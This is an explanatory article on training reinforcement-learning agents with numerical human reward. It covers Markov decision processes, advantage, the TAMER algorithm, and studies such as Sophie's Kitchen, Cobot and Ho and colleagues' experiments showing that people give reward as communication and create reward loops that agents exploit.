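# Training agents with numerical human reward, and the limits of such feedback

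## The basic problem: an agent, a trainer and a number

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A programmer usually writes the rule for the reward in advance, such as a game score or a penalty for every step a robot takes. In learning from human reward, a person called the trainer replaces that rule, watching the agent act and sending it positive numbers for approval and negative numbers for disapproval. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) lists Tetris players, a simulated cook and physical robots among the agents people have trained this way.

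A session from one of Knox and Stone's own experiments is typical. They recruited trainers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid jobs, and asked each to teach a simulated robot frog to find water as fast as possible. The frog lives in a maze of 30 cells, and the shortest route from its starting cell to the water takes 19 moves. The trainer first steers the frog to the water three times with the arrow keys. Then the arrow keys stop working and the frog moves by itself, about once every 0.8 seconds. Pressing the slash key gives reward and makes the screen flash blue; pressing "z" gives punishment and makes it flash red. The trainer is told that the job is like training a dog, that rapid presses send a stronger signal and that small delays do no harm. After a practice round, the trainer has about three minutes for the actual training.

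The program counts each press as +1 or −1. The experimenters did not tell the trainers this, and let them decide what deserved a press. A trainer might press for every step they would have taken themselves, or only when the agent reached the water.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers describe a task like the frog's as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the cell the frog is in) and a set of actions (up, down, left, right). Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

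An ordinary Markov decision process also has a programmed reward, a number R(s,a) that code computes for taking action a in state s. The agent's aim is to earn a high return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones weighted less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now.

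Three further quantities measure how good a situation or a choice is, always relative to some policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

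A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action beats what the policy would achieve on average from that state.

For example, suppose the robot is in a corridor with three states, Far, Near and Water. It can go forward or back. Going forward takes it from Far to Near and from Near to Water, where the episode ends. Going back takes it from Near to Far, but if it goes back in Far, it bumps into a wall and stays put. The programmed reward is 11 for stepping into the water and 0 for everything else (11 makes the sums come out whole), and γ is 0.5.

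Suppose the robot's policy is to flip a coin at every step. Its values must then satisfy two equations:

V(Near) = ½ × 11 + ½ × 0.5 × V(Far)

V(Far) = ½ × 0.5 × V(Near) + ½ × 0.5 × V(Far)

The solution is V(Near) = 6 and V(Far) = 2. We get the action values by looking one step ahead. Going forward from Far gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 6, which the discount halves, so Q(Far, forward) = 3. Going back from Near leads to a state worth 2, also halved, so Q(Near, back) = 1. The table compares the coin-flipping policy with one that always goes forward.

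| State and action | Q, coin-flipping | Advantage, coin-flipping | Q, always forward | Advantage, always forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, forward | 3 | +1 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Far, back | 1 | −1 | 2.75 | −2.75 |
| Near, forward | 11 | +5 | 11 | 0 |
| Near, back | 1 | −5 | 2.75 | −8.25 |

An action's advantage, unlike its immediate reward, depends on how well the agent already behaves. The step from Near into the water earns 11 under either policy, but its advantage falls from +5 to 0 once the robot always goes forward, because the step is then no better than what the robot does anyway.

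The discount factor matters just as much. With γ = 0, both actions in Far have a value of 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer one to the other. With γ = 1, the coin-flipping robot can expect a total reward of 11 from either state, whichever way it steps first, because it eventually reaches the water and delay does not reduce the reward. A programmer who wants the robot to reach the goal quickly can instead set the reward to −1 for every step that does not reach it, which Knox and Stone give as an example of a simple reward for such tasks.

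A person watching the corridor can instead press the reward key as soon as the robot takes its first step from Far towards Near, long before it gets wet.

### The shaping problem

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, called the task of learning from such key presses the shaping problem. The agent receives a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action in each. A trainer who understands some measure of good performance watches and occasionally gives the agent positive and negative numbers h₁, h₂, …, which correlate with the trainer's opinion of the agent's recent behavior. The agent must learn the best possible policy, as judged by the trainer's measure, from this information alone.

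Knox and Stone model the setting as an MDP\R, a Markov decision process without a reward function. They removed the programmed reward because it would already determine which policies are best, and they wanted the trainer to have full control.

Much of the difficulty comes from how little the definition requires the trainer to supply. The trainer's signals are occasional, so silence might mean indifference, satisfaction or an absent trainer. They only correlate with the trainer's opinion, so some will be wrong. They refer to recent behaviour without marking which part of it, so the agent has to work out which earlier actions each signal refers to, a problem called credit assignment. The agent also never observes the performance measure itself. Knox and Stone's solution, a framework called TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's signals and picks the action with the highest prediction.

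In reinforcement learning, "shaping" more often means adding an extra signal to the programmed reward to speed up learning, but Knox and Stone use the word in its older sense, from animal training.

### Why train an agent this way

The simplest reason to train an agent this way is that the trainer need not write any code. Far more people can recognise a well-behaved robot than can write a function that computes good behaviour from sensor readings. In each of the two tasks Knox and Stone tested in 2009, at least a quarter of the trainers did not know how to program. Trainers can also change their minds halfway through and start rewarding something else. Knox and Stone also considered the damage that mistakes can do. A car should not have to learn to drive by crashing into barriers, and a person's knowledge could spare it many of the failed attempts of trial and error.

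The main alternative is demonstration. The trainer controls the agent, by remote control or with their own body, while the agent records the action taken in each state and generalises from the record. A demonstration contains a lot of information, but the trainer has to be able to give one. Some robots have too many moving parts to control with a simple set of controls, and flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert. Knox and Stone argue that a person who could do neither can still judge the result and press a key. The argument is sensible, but the frog experiment does not test it, because every trainer had already steered the frog to the water. They later claim that giving reward takes less expertise and mental effort than demonstrating, but they describe this as speculation.

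In this literature, advice means recommending an action for a certain condition, as in "if the ball is close, kick it". One sentence of advice can replace a great many key presses. In 2009 most programs that accepted advice needed it in a scripting or programming language, which excluded the people without programming skills whom human reward was supposed to include. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle. Knox and Stone's other objection has held up better: a trainer often knows that the agent did badly without knowing why, and can then evaluate the agent but not advise it.

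Comparison feedback also requires a person only to judge behaviour, by saying which of two behaviours is better without giving either a number. It needs two behaviours to compare, whereas with human reward a trainer can press a key to evaluate a single action as it happens.

So the case for human reward is that it demands little of the trainer, but each signal carries very little information. A press of "z" does not indicate which of the frog's moves was wrong, what would have been right, or where the water is.

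### From pigeons to robot dogs

The frog experiment's comparison with dog training has a history. In the American psychologist B. F. Skinner's early studies of how rats learn to press levers, an apparatus delivered the food automatically. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), Skinner first tried delivering it by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill. A person watched the bird and decided, moment by moment, which movements were close enough to earn food.

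Skinner brought the method to the public in 1951 with *How to Teach Animals*, which explained how to get a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. At first the trainer rewards any movement, then only turning towards the cupboard, then only moving closer, and finally only movements that bring the nose near the handle. Skinner estimated that this would take even a beginner about five minutes. Timing is the hard part, because a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect and nobody can deliver food that fast. The trainer therefore starts by pairing food with a sharp sound from a toy noisemaker called a cricket, until the sound itself works as a reward.

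Peterson thinks Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way when the article appeared. *Look* magazine asked for proof and brought him a Dalmatian called Agnes, and within twenty minutes he had trained her to run up a wall. Peterson adds that Skinner was lucky with the breed, because Dalmatians jump.

Dog trainers later adopted the noisemaker, now known as the clicker, and roboticists borrowed from the same psychology. Saksida and Touretzky (1997), in *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, trained a wheeled robot on several tasks that were variations on a built-in behavior, pursuing objects. Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000), in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*, built clicker training into animated creatures. Kaplan, Oudeyer and Kubinyi (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, applied it to AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog.

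The patent *Training of autonomous robots* describes a lesson with AIBO in which the word "good" replaces the click, and "Bravo!" or a pat on the head replaces the treat. Suppose the trainer wants the robot to dig. From a sitting position, it pushes with both front legs, and the trainer says nothing. It then lifts its left front leg as if to wave, which is closer to digging, so the trainer says "good". When it digs, the trainer says "Bravo!" and adds the command word. This resembles a dog's learning only loosely, because engineers had already programmed all the behaviours and a graph of which could follow which. Hearing "good" makes the robot try behaviours near the last one on that graph.

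These systems showed that an owner could guide a machine with only a signal of approval. It is harder to judge how well they learned because, as Knox and Stone point out, neither the AIBO work nor a similar project with a simulated dog measured performance against an explicit standard. They add that it was unclear whether either method would extend to more complex tasks. Treating each signal as a number made such questions easier to study because it connected the trainer's approval to the mathematics of states, returns and values.

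### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

Skinner's article ends with a warning about people. A busy mother ignores her child's quiet requests and answers only when the child raises its voice. The child gets louder, the mother gets used to it, and soon she answers only still louder calls. She is training the child to be noisy, even though she wants it to be quiet.

An agent that learns from human reward can go wrong in the same way, through a mismatch between what Knox and Stone call the task objective and the learning objective. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and the agent has no access to it. The learning objective is the quantity that the agent's algorithm tries to maximise, for example the expected sum of all future human reward. The agent's designer chooses the learning objective, including its discount factor, before training starts.

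The corridor shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the trainer wants the robot to reach the water, and sensibly gives +1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back, while the robot maximises the sum of future human reward with γ = 1. Walking straight to the water earns 2, and then the episode ends. Stepping back and forth between Far and Near earns +1 every second step, indefinitely. The best policy for the learning objective therefore never reaches the water, even though the trainer made no mistaken presses.

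An agent can therefore fail in two ways. If it is poor at maximising its learning objective, a better algorithm or more computing power may help. If it maximises that objective well and still does the wrong thing, the designer has to change the objective, because a better algorithm will only make the agent do the wrong thing more reliably. Experimenters can tell the two failures apart because they assign the task themselves and can count the steps to the water. Someone training a robot at home has only their own impression of how the robot is doing.

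## What people mean when they give reward

To choose a learning objective, a designer has to guess what the trainer will mean by the numbers. Many early systems fed human reward into an algorithm built for programmed reward. That works as intended only if people rate what the agent has just done and would give the same behaviour the same number on another occasion. Researchers have tested both assumptions by asking people to train an agent and studying the numbers they sent, and neither assumption holds up well.

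### Sophie's Kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, used a video game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, has to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. It must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a programmed reward of −1.

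The trainer dragged the mouse up to make a bar greener or down to make it redder, then released the button to send a reward between −1 and 1. The agent, Sophie, did not wait for this reward. The trainer could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The program recorded these clicks, but the learning algorithm ignored them and treated every reward alike. The algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the action values Q(s,a) from experience, and its discount factor was 0.75.

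Eighteen people played. They were told that they could not tell Sophie what to do and could only send feedback. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end. All but one taught Sophie the task.

Many players also ignored the instructions. In reinforcement learning, a reward refers to the current state or the last action, so an object reward should concern the object Sophie has just used. For eight of the players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned an object she had just used. The clearest examples are rewards for an empty bowl or tray that is still on the shelf while Sophie faces it. No sensible way to bake the cake involves leaving it there, so these rewards cannot be praise for progress. Fifteen of the 18 players gave them, apparently to get Sophie to pick the object up. In interviews, many players said they had used object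 rewards to point out what Sophie should use next. Others said they never understood what these rewards did, so some of the rewards may have been experiments. Whatever the players meant, the algorithm credited the rewards to Sophie's last action.

The players also changed their habits as they worked out how Sophie learned. Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to lose interest and send fewer rewards, but the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, and by the third quarter many players were sending about one reward per action. A Q-learning agent explores more or less at random and shows little of what it has learned until it restarts after a failure, so Sophie seemed to improve in jumps. Players reported that they gave more feedback once they realised it was working, even without an immediate reaction. Over the same period, many stopped clicking on objects because they had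 correctly concluded that it made no difference. This timing suits people better than Q-learning, which benefits most from early rewards.

### More praise than blame

Most of the rewards that Sophie's players sent (69.8%) were positive. Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was doing most things wrong. Praise for Sophie's progress therefore does not seem to fully explain why positive rewards were more common.

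Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several players said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Or people may give up on punishment because it seems to have no effect. A Q-learning agent does not visibly react to a −1, so a person could easily think it had ignored the feedback. Thomaz and colleagues proposed having Sophie undo its last action after a negative reward, for example by putting down what it had just picked up, so that the trainer could see a response.

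Knox and Stone found a still stronger bias in the records of two of their earlier experiments. In one, 27 people trained agents to play Tetris, and in the other, 19 people trained a simulated car to reach the top of a hill by rocking back and forth between two slopes. When they added up each trainer's rewards, 45 of the 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive than negative reward.

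However, the bias depends on the agent as well as the trainer. All 46 trainers taught agents built to maximize only the immediate reward. In the frog maze, Knox and Stone varied the agent's discount factor, with seven to ten trainers for each value. At a discount factor of 0, every trainer gave more positive than negative reward, but at 0.99 and 1, most gave more negative than positive. One trainer, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the reward key got little response and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." This fits the second explanation, that people use the key that seems to have an effect.

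When a trainer gives more praise than criticism, an agent that adds up future rewards can get stuck in a loop, like the robot that stepped back and forth in the corridor instead of going to the water. Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop that earns net positive reward on each pass.

### Cobot and its many trainers

Sophie's players had one job and were paid according to the result. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a learning agent among people who had no obligation to train it. The agent, Cobot, was connected as an ordinary character to LambdaMOO, a text-based online world founded in 1990. Users there move between rooms, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" to act. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people.

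Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users, or start a "roll call", a local word game in which users sign up to a sentiment they share. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish", and hugging or spanking Cobot also counted, but for less. Cobot applied all feedback to the most recent action it had chosen. This caused some errors because Cobot also replied when people spoke to it, and a user who rewarded a funny reply unknowingly rewarded the last action Cobot had chosen on its own.

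Different users wanted different things, so Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was present. This also stopped the most active trainers from deciding how Cobot treated everyone else.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. Cobot learned little about most users' preferences because they gave it so little feedback. But one user, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for User M 99% of the time.

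Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues argue that the measure is at fault. People in LambdaMOO value novelty, so their preferences change, and an action they enjoy at first may later annoy them. People who are satisfied also stop giving feedback. Two dedicated trainers, User M and User S, gave less feedback as time went on, even though Cobot had learned what each of them liked and behaved accordingly when they were in the room. They may also just have got tired of typing, which would produce the same decline. In any case, a designer cannot read a fall in human reward as a fall in performance, and an algorithm needs some policy for interpreting a lack of feedback, which a later section discusses.

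The rate of feedback rose for Sophie and fell for Cobot, but the two results are compatible. Sophie's players were discovering, within one session, that their rewards had an effect, while Cobot's dedicated trainers had months to get what they wanted.

### Reinforcement or communication

If people use rewards to point at objects and encourage a pupil, then stop giving them once satisfied, perhaps they are not trying to supply a quantity for the agent to maximise. Ho and colleagues turned this idea into two hypotheses that an experiment could tell apart. They first published the hypotheses in 2015 (Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*) and tested them at greater length in 2019 (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*).

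Suppose parents give a two-year-old a sweet for using the toilet. According to the reinforcement hypothesis, the parents expect the child to think that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets. According to the communication hypothesis, they expect the child to infer from the sweet that using the toilet is right.

Each hypothesis goes with a kind of learner. A reward-maximising learner treats the feedback as reward and looks for the policy with the highest return. An action-signalling learner treats the feedback as evidence about the target policy π\*, the behaviour the trainer has in mind. It starts with a probability for each possible target and updates it after each piece of feedback f on an action a in a state s:

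P(π\* given the feedback) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ given s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ given s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

Suppose a dog thinks it equally likely that its owner wants it to follow the path or to cross the garden, and expects praise for 90% of correct steps and 10% of incorrect ones. After one praised step along the path, the dog is 90% sure that its owner wants it to follow the path. After a second praised step, it is almost 99% sure. Further praise makes the dog a little more certain, but gives it no reason to go back and repeat a praised step.

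Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that learners do better to treat feedback as information. They imagine a toddler trying to open a box while her mother smiles and encourages her. When the mother leaves, the toddler keeps trying and eventually succeeds. A child who tried only for the smiles would have no reason to continue after her mother left. The argument is theoretical and does not show what trainers actually do when they give feedback.

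For a single action, such as pressing a lever, both hypotheses predict the same feedback. Their predictions differ when the task takes several steps. In the virtual dog-training task, a dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house at the top right. The dog must stay out of a garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right, so the correct route is up, up, right, right. A trainer who wants to communicate should praise every correct step and scold every wrong one. But the dog could go up, up and right, then down, down and left through the garden to where it started. The first three steps are correct, the next two are wrong, and the last is correct because it takes the dog out of the garden. With four praises and two scoldings for each lap, a dog that maximises reward will keep circling and never go into the house. A trainer who wants to reinforce should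 therefore prevent such circuits, for example by giving reward only at the house or by punishing wrong steps more heavily.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online saw 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible move on the grid. They rated each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to "a few delicious treats". With each rating coded from −1 to 1, their feedback for the six-step lap added up to +1.20 on average. They had also answered questions about what dogs like, and 35 of the 39 thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Ho and colleagues used the trainers' own answers to such questions to determine that 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive circuit.

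These 39 people showed no preference for praise, with an average response of −0.03. Unlike Sophie's players, they had to respond to every step, and they saw every possible step exactly once. Perhaps much of the positive bias in sessions where feedback is optional comes from people praising good moves and ignoring bad ones.

The slider mixed physical and verbal feedback, which might have confused people, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 others. Half used a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used a purely verbal one, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. People created circuits at almost the same rate with both scales, 36 of 40 with the physical one and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

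Only some of these trainers were communicating in the strict sense. Ho and colleagues grouped the original 39 by their patterns of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they had probably understood the task. They may have meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later.

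### When the dog really learns

A trainer might create a circuit by accident, then remove it on seeing the dog run in circles. Ho and colleagues tested this in three experiments, each with 180 new participants, who trained learners that responded to their feedback. Some participants trained an action-signalling learner, and others trained one of four kinds of reward-maximising learner. Each learner practised for ten "days" of at most ten steps each. The learner was a dog in two of the experiments and a four-year-old boy in the third, where he had muddy shoes and had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

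People taught every kind of learner to keep to the path. They also taught the action-signalling learners to finish the task, but usually failed with the reward-maximising ones, which went back and forth collecting positive rewards. Those learners were able to learn the task, since in simulations a trainer program taught it to all of them by giving a large reward at the goal and punishing backward steps and garden tiles. The human trainers did not cut their rewards for the early steps any faster when the learner was exploiting those rewards. In the first of the three experiments, they even gave slightly more reward to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

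This is good evidence that people do not design their rewards as incentives, but weaker evidence about what they do intend. Ho and colleagues note that people who understand reinforcement learning also create positive circuits by mistake, so a circuit alone does not prove that the trainer was trying to communicate. The trainers' persistence is stronger evidence, since they watched the circuits happen and kept praising, but someone who wanted to give incentives and could not see what was wrong might have done the same. Ho and colleagues also accept that people may mix the two strategies. Praise can serve as a natural sign for "correct" only because it is pleasant, which is why nobody would expect a dog to work out that a shock meant "well done".

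One result does not fit the simple version of the communication hypothesis, in which feedback depends only on whether a step is correct. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog whose improvement was programmed in advance. The dog did the task perfectly for seven straight days, during which the rewards for its correct steps shrank but never reached zero. When it walked the six-step lap on the twelfth day, the total reward was no longer clearly different from zero. The steps were as correct as before, but the dog had become good at them.

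### The same step after different histories

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, directly tested whether feedback on an action depends on how well the agent has been behaving, which they call policy-dependent feedback. They note that a drop in the amount of feedback is poor evidence of this, since trainers may just be tired, so they looked for a change between positive and negative feedback instead.

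Their participants, also recruited online, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The dog could take three routes. The "bad" route went straight through the green tiles, the "alright" one avoided them but took a detour, and the "good" one was the shortest that avoided them. Participants learned at the start that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and saw examples of each. After every step they set a slider labeled from shock to treats, which the experimenters coded from −50 to 50.

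The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. On its first two walks it took the route that matched its description, and on the third it took the alright route, whatever its history. The experimenters compared the feedback on the first step of the third walk, which was the same step from the same tile for everyone.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
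|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

This is a problem for any algorithm that assumes each action in each state has one true human reward, and that each button press is a noisy measurement of it. Suppose such an algorithm trains the dog from scratch. While the dog is still trampling the green tiles, the trainer rewards the detour, and the algorithm records that the detour is good. Later the trainer punishes the detour to get the shortest route. The algorithm treats the two signals as conflicting measurements of one quantity and averages them, although the trainer was consistently asking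 for improvement. Conversely, if a trainer stops praising a step that the dog has mastered, the algorithm may infer that the step has lost its value.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage, which also falls towards zero for a good action as the agent adopts it. Their algorithm COACH, which a later section describes, builds on this idea.

The numbers in the table are better evidence that feedback depends on the policy than that it matches the advantage. A dog that has taken the alright route twice and takes it again is doing as well as its current policy, so the advantage of its first step is about zero, but people gave it −18.3. The advantage should also be lowest for the dog that had been good, since that dog was getting worse, but the average feedback was lower for the dog that had stayed the same. Perhaps people were annoyed that two rounds of feedback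 had changed nothing, or they compared the dog's behavior with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

The experiment also measured only one step, taken on one small grid by a dog that could not learn. Participants had heard their dog described as bad, alright or good before they began, which may have made them think about improvement. They also had to respond to every step, whereas a trainer with a reward key can ignore a mediocre one. A single clear case is enough to refute the claim that feedback never depends on the agent's policy, and the shrinking rewards for the dog that had mastered its task are further evidence against it. But the experiment does not show how strong the effect is over an hour of training, or with a physical robot that makes thirty decisions a second, too many for anyone to judge one by one.

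## Learning to predict the trainer's reward

The programs behind Sophie and Cobot fed human reward into algorithms built for programmed reward. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed treating each signal as a judgment of what the agent has just done. The agent then only has to learn which actions the trainer approves of, which is simpler than discovering which behaviour leads to the most reward in the long run.

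TAMER is short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The agent has a reward predictor, Ĥ(s,a), that estimates the human reward for taking action a in state s. H is the trainer's actual pattern of reward, which the agent observes only through the trainer's signals. At each step the agent takes the available action with the highest predicted reward. It ignores later rewards, so the discount factor is 0.

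### Why looking one step ahead can be enough

With most programmed rewards, an agent this short-sighted would learn nothing useful. A program learning checkers typically gets a reward of 0 until the game ends, and then has to work out which moves won or lost it. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, point out that a human trainer can punish a bad checkers move immediately, even if it loses no pieces, because the trainer knows where it leads. Since the trainer has already looked ahead, the number serves as a label on the move. Learning to predict labels from examples is supervised learning, which doesn't require tracing a distant reward back to its causes.

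In the corridor from the first section, an agent that added up all of its trainer's future rewards went back and forth forever. When a TAMER agent trained by the same person is next to the water, it predicts a reward of +1 for going forward and 0 for going back, so it walks in. A later section examines what happens between these extremes as the discount factor rises.

In exchange, the trainer has to look ahead. A person who rewarded the frog only when it reached the water would teach a TAMER agent almost nothing about the 18 moves before the last one. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm* tested this dependence on the trainer's foresight with simulated feedback on a 10-by-10 grid.

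In this 2021 experiment, TAMER did badly when the feedback was the grid's ordinary reward, which reflects only what has just happened. It also did badly when the feedback was the advantage, although MacGlashan and colleagues had earlier found that it worked well with advantages.

The predictions do not have to be accurate. The agent behaves as the trainer wants as long as it ranks the actions in each state correctly:

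Ĥ(s,a₁) > Ĥ(s,a₂) exactly when H(s,a₁) > H(s,a₂)

If a trainer would give +1 to one action and −1 to another, a model that predicts 0.02 and −0.01 leads to the same choice as a perfect one. This matters because trainers lose patience long before the predictions could reach their true values. Knox, Fasel and Stone add that, from what they have observed, most trainers do not have one ideal policy in mind but accept any that seems good enough, and may accept more policies if they get bored.

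### The algorithm step by step

The 2009 version of TAMER repeats the following loop at every time step:

1. Read h, the total of the trainer's signals since the previous step.
2. If h is not 0, compute the prediction error for the previous action: error = h − Ĥ(s,a).
3. Use the error to adjust the model.
4. Observe the new state.
5. Compute Ĥ for each available action and take the action with the highest value.
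6. Wait for the next step.

The model can be anything that learns by supervised learning. Knox and Stone used a linear one, which describes each state and action by a list of numbers called features, f₁, f₂ and so on, and multiplies each feature by a weight:

Ĥ(s,a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

All the learning happens in the weights. After each signal, the agent changes every weight by a small amount:

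new wᵢ = old wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ

This is gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that shrinks the squared error fastest. The step size α controls how far they move. If the trainer gave more reward than the model predicted, the weights of the features that were present go up, and if the trainer gave less, they go down. A feature with a value of 0 had no part in the prediction, so its weight stays the same.

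The features determine how widely the agent generalizes from feedback. For Tetris, Knox and Stone described the board with 22 numbers, including the heights of the ten columns, the height of the tallest, the nine differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them. They described an action by how much it changes each of these numbers. If a trainer punishes a placement that leaves a hole, the weight for holes falls, and the agent then predicts less reward for any placement that makes a hole, even on boards it has never seen. The game has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible boards, far too many for an agent to learn about each one separately.

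Step 2 skips the update when h is 0. Knox and Stone explain that a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left because the agent is now good enough. If the agent treated silence as a reward of 0, its predictions for its best actions would drift down towards 0 after a satisfied trainer left, until it predicted higher rewards for actions that the trainer liked less. But skipping the update also discards information, because many people seem to praise good moves and ignore mediocre ones, and a TAMER agent learns nothing directly from the moves they ignore.

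Step 5 always picks the action with the highest prediction. Most reinforcement learning agents take a random action now and then so that they keep trying new ones, but Knox and Stone found that TAMER agents did not need to, because the trainer drives the exploration. Each time the trainer punishes an action, the prediction for that action falls, until another action has a higher prediction and the agent tries it instead. This fails if the trainer has not thought of the best action, or keeps praising one that is merely acceptable.

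In the Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone seem to have coached trainers on how to make the agent explore. If a desired behaviour was not appearing, they advised trainers to punish more and praise less until it did, and then to reward it heavily. Trainers without this coaching may be less effective at getting an agent to explore.

Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they recommended models that learn from each signal as it arrives and give more weight to recent ones. Such a model can adapt to the trainer's changing standards, but it may overwrite what it learned earlier. A later section describes this problem on a physical robot.

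### Credit for delayed feedback

The loop above assumes that each signal refers to the previous action. This is reasonable in Tetris because the agent places less than one piece per second, and the experimenters told trainers to judge each placement while the next piece was falling. The only drawback was that the agent might repeat a bad move once before the punishment for it arrived.

In Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car up a hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. By the time the trainer has seen an action, judged it and pressed a key, the agent has taken several more. Knox and Stone handle this with a probability distribution f over the trainer's delay. They assume that each signal refers to a single action, which they accept will sometimes be wrong. The credit for an action is then the probability that the signal was about it. For an action that began t₂ seconds before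 the signal and ended t₁ seconds before it,

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

The distribution gives no probability to delays under 0.2 seconds, because people cannot respond that fast. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone made every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely. If a key press arrives just as a step ends, each step's credit is the time it spent in the window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press, divided by the window's length of 0.4 seconds.

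| Step | Time before the key press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | 0 s | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

To see the effect on learning, take a simplified car that can only push left or right. It gains speed when it pushes in the direction it is already rolling. Suppose the model has one weight for each combination of rolling and pushing:

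- pushing right while rolling right: 0.4
- pushing right while rolling left: 0.2
- pushing left, whichever way the car is rolling: 0

The car therefore always pushes right. In the first two of the last four steps it was rolling left, so pushing right braked it. In the last two it was rolling right. The trainer disapproves of the braking and presses the punishment key, so h = −1.

The agent first adds up the features, each multiplied by its step's credit. Pushing right while rolling right gets 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and pushing right while rolling left gets 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75. The update follows, with a step size of 0.4 to make the change easy to see:

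prediction = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.25

error = −1 − 0.25 = −1.25

new weight, rolling right = 0.4 + 0.4 × (−1.25) × 0.25 = 0.275

new weight, rolling left = 0.2 + 0.4 × (−1.25) × 0.75 = −0.175

When the car next rolls left, the prediction is −0.175 for pushing right and still 0 for pushing left, so the car tries pushing left, which is correct. When it rolls right, it still pushes right. The prediction for this correct action fell from 0.4 to 0.275 only because the action was inside the window, and later praise can restore it.

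Knox and Stone's agents used much smaller steps, of 0.01 or less. With a step of 0.01, the trainer would have to punish the same sequence 23 times before the car changed its behaviour. An untrained agent with every weight at 0 changes its choice after a single punishment, however small the step, because any negative prediction is lower than 0.

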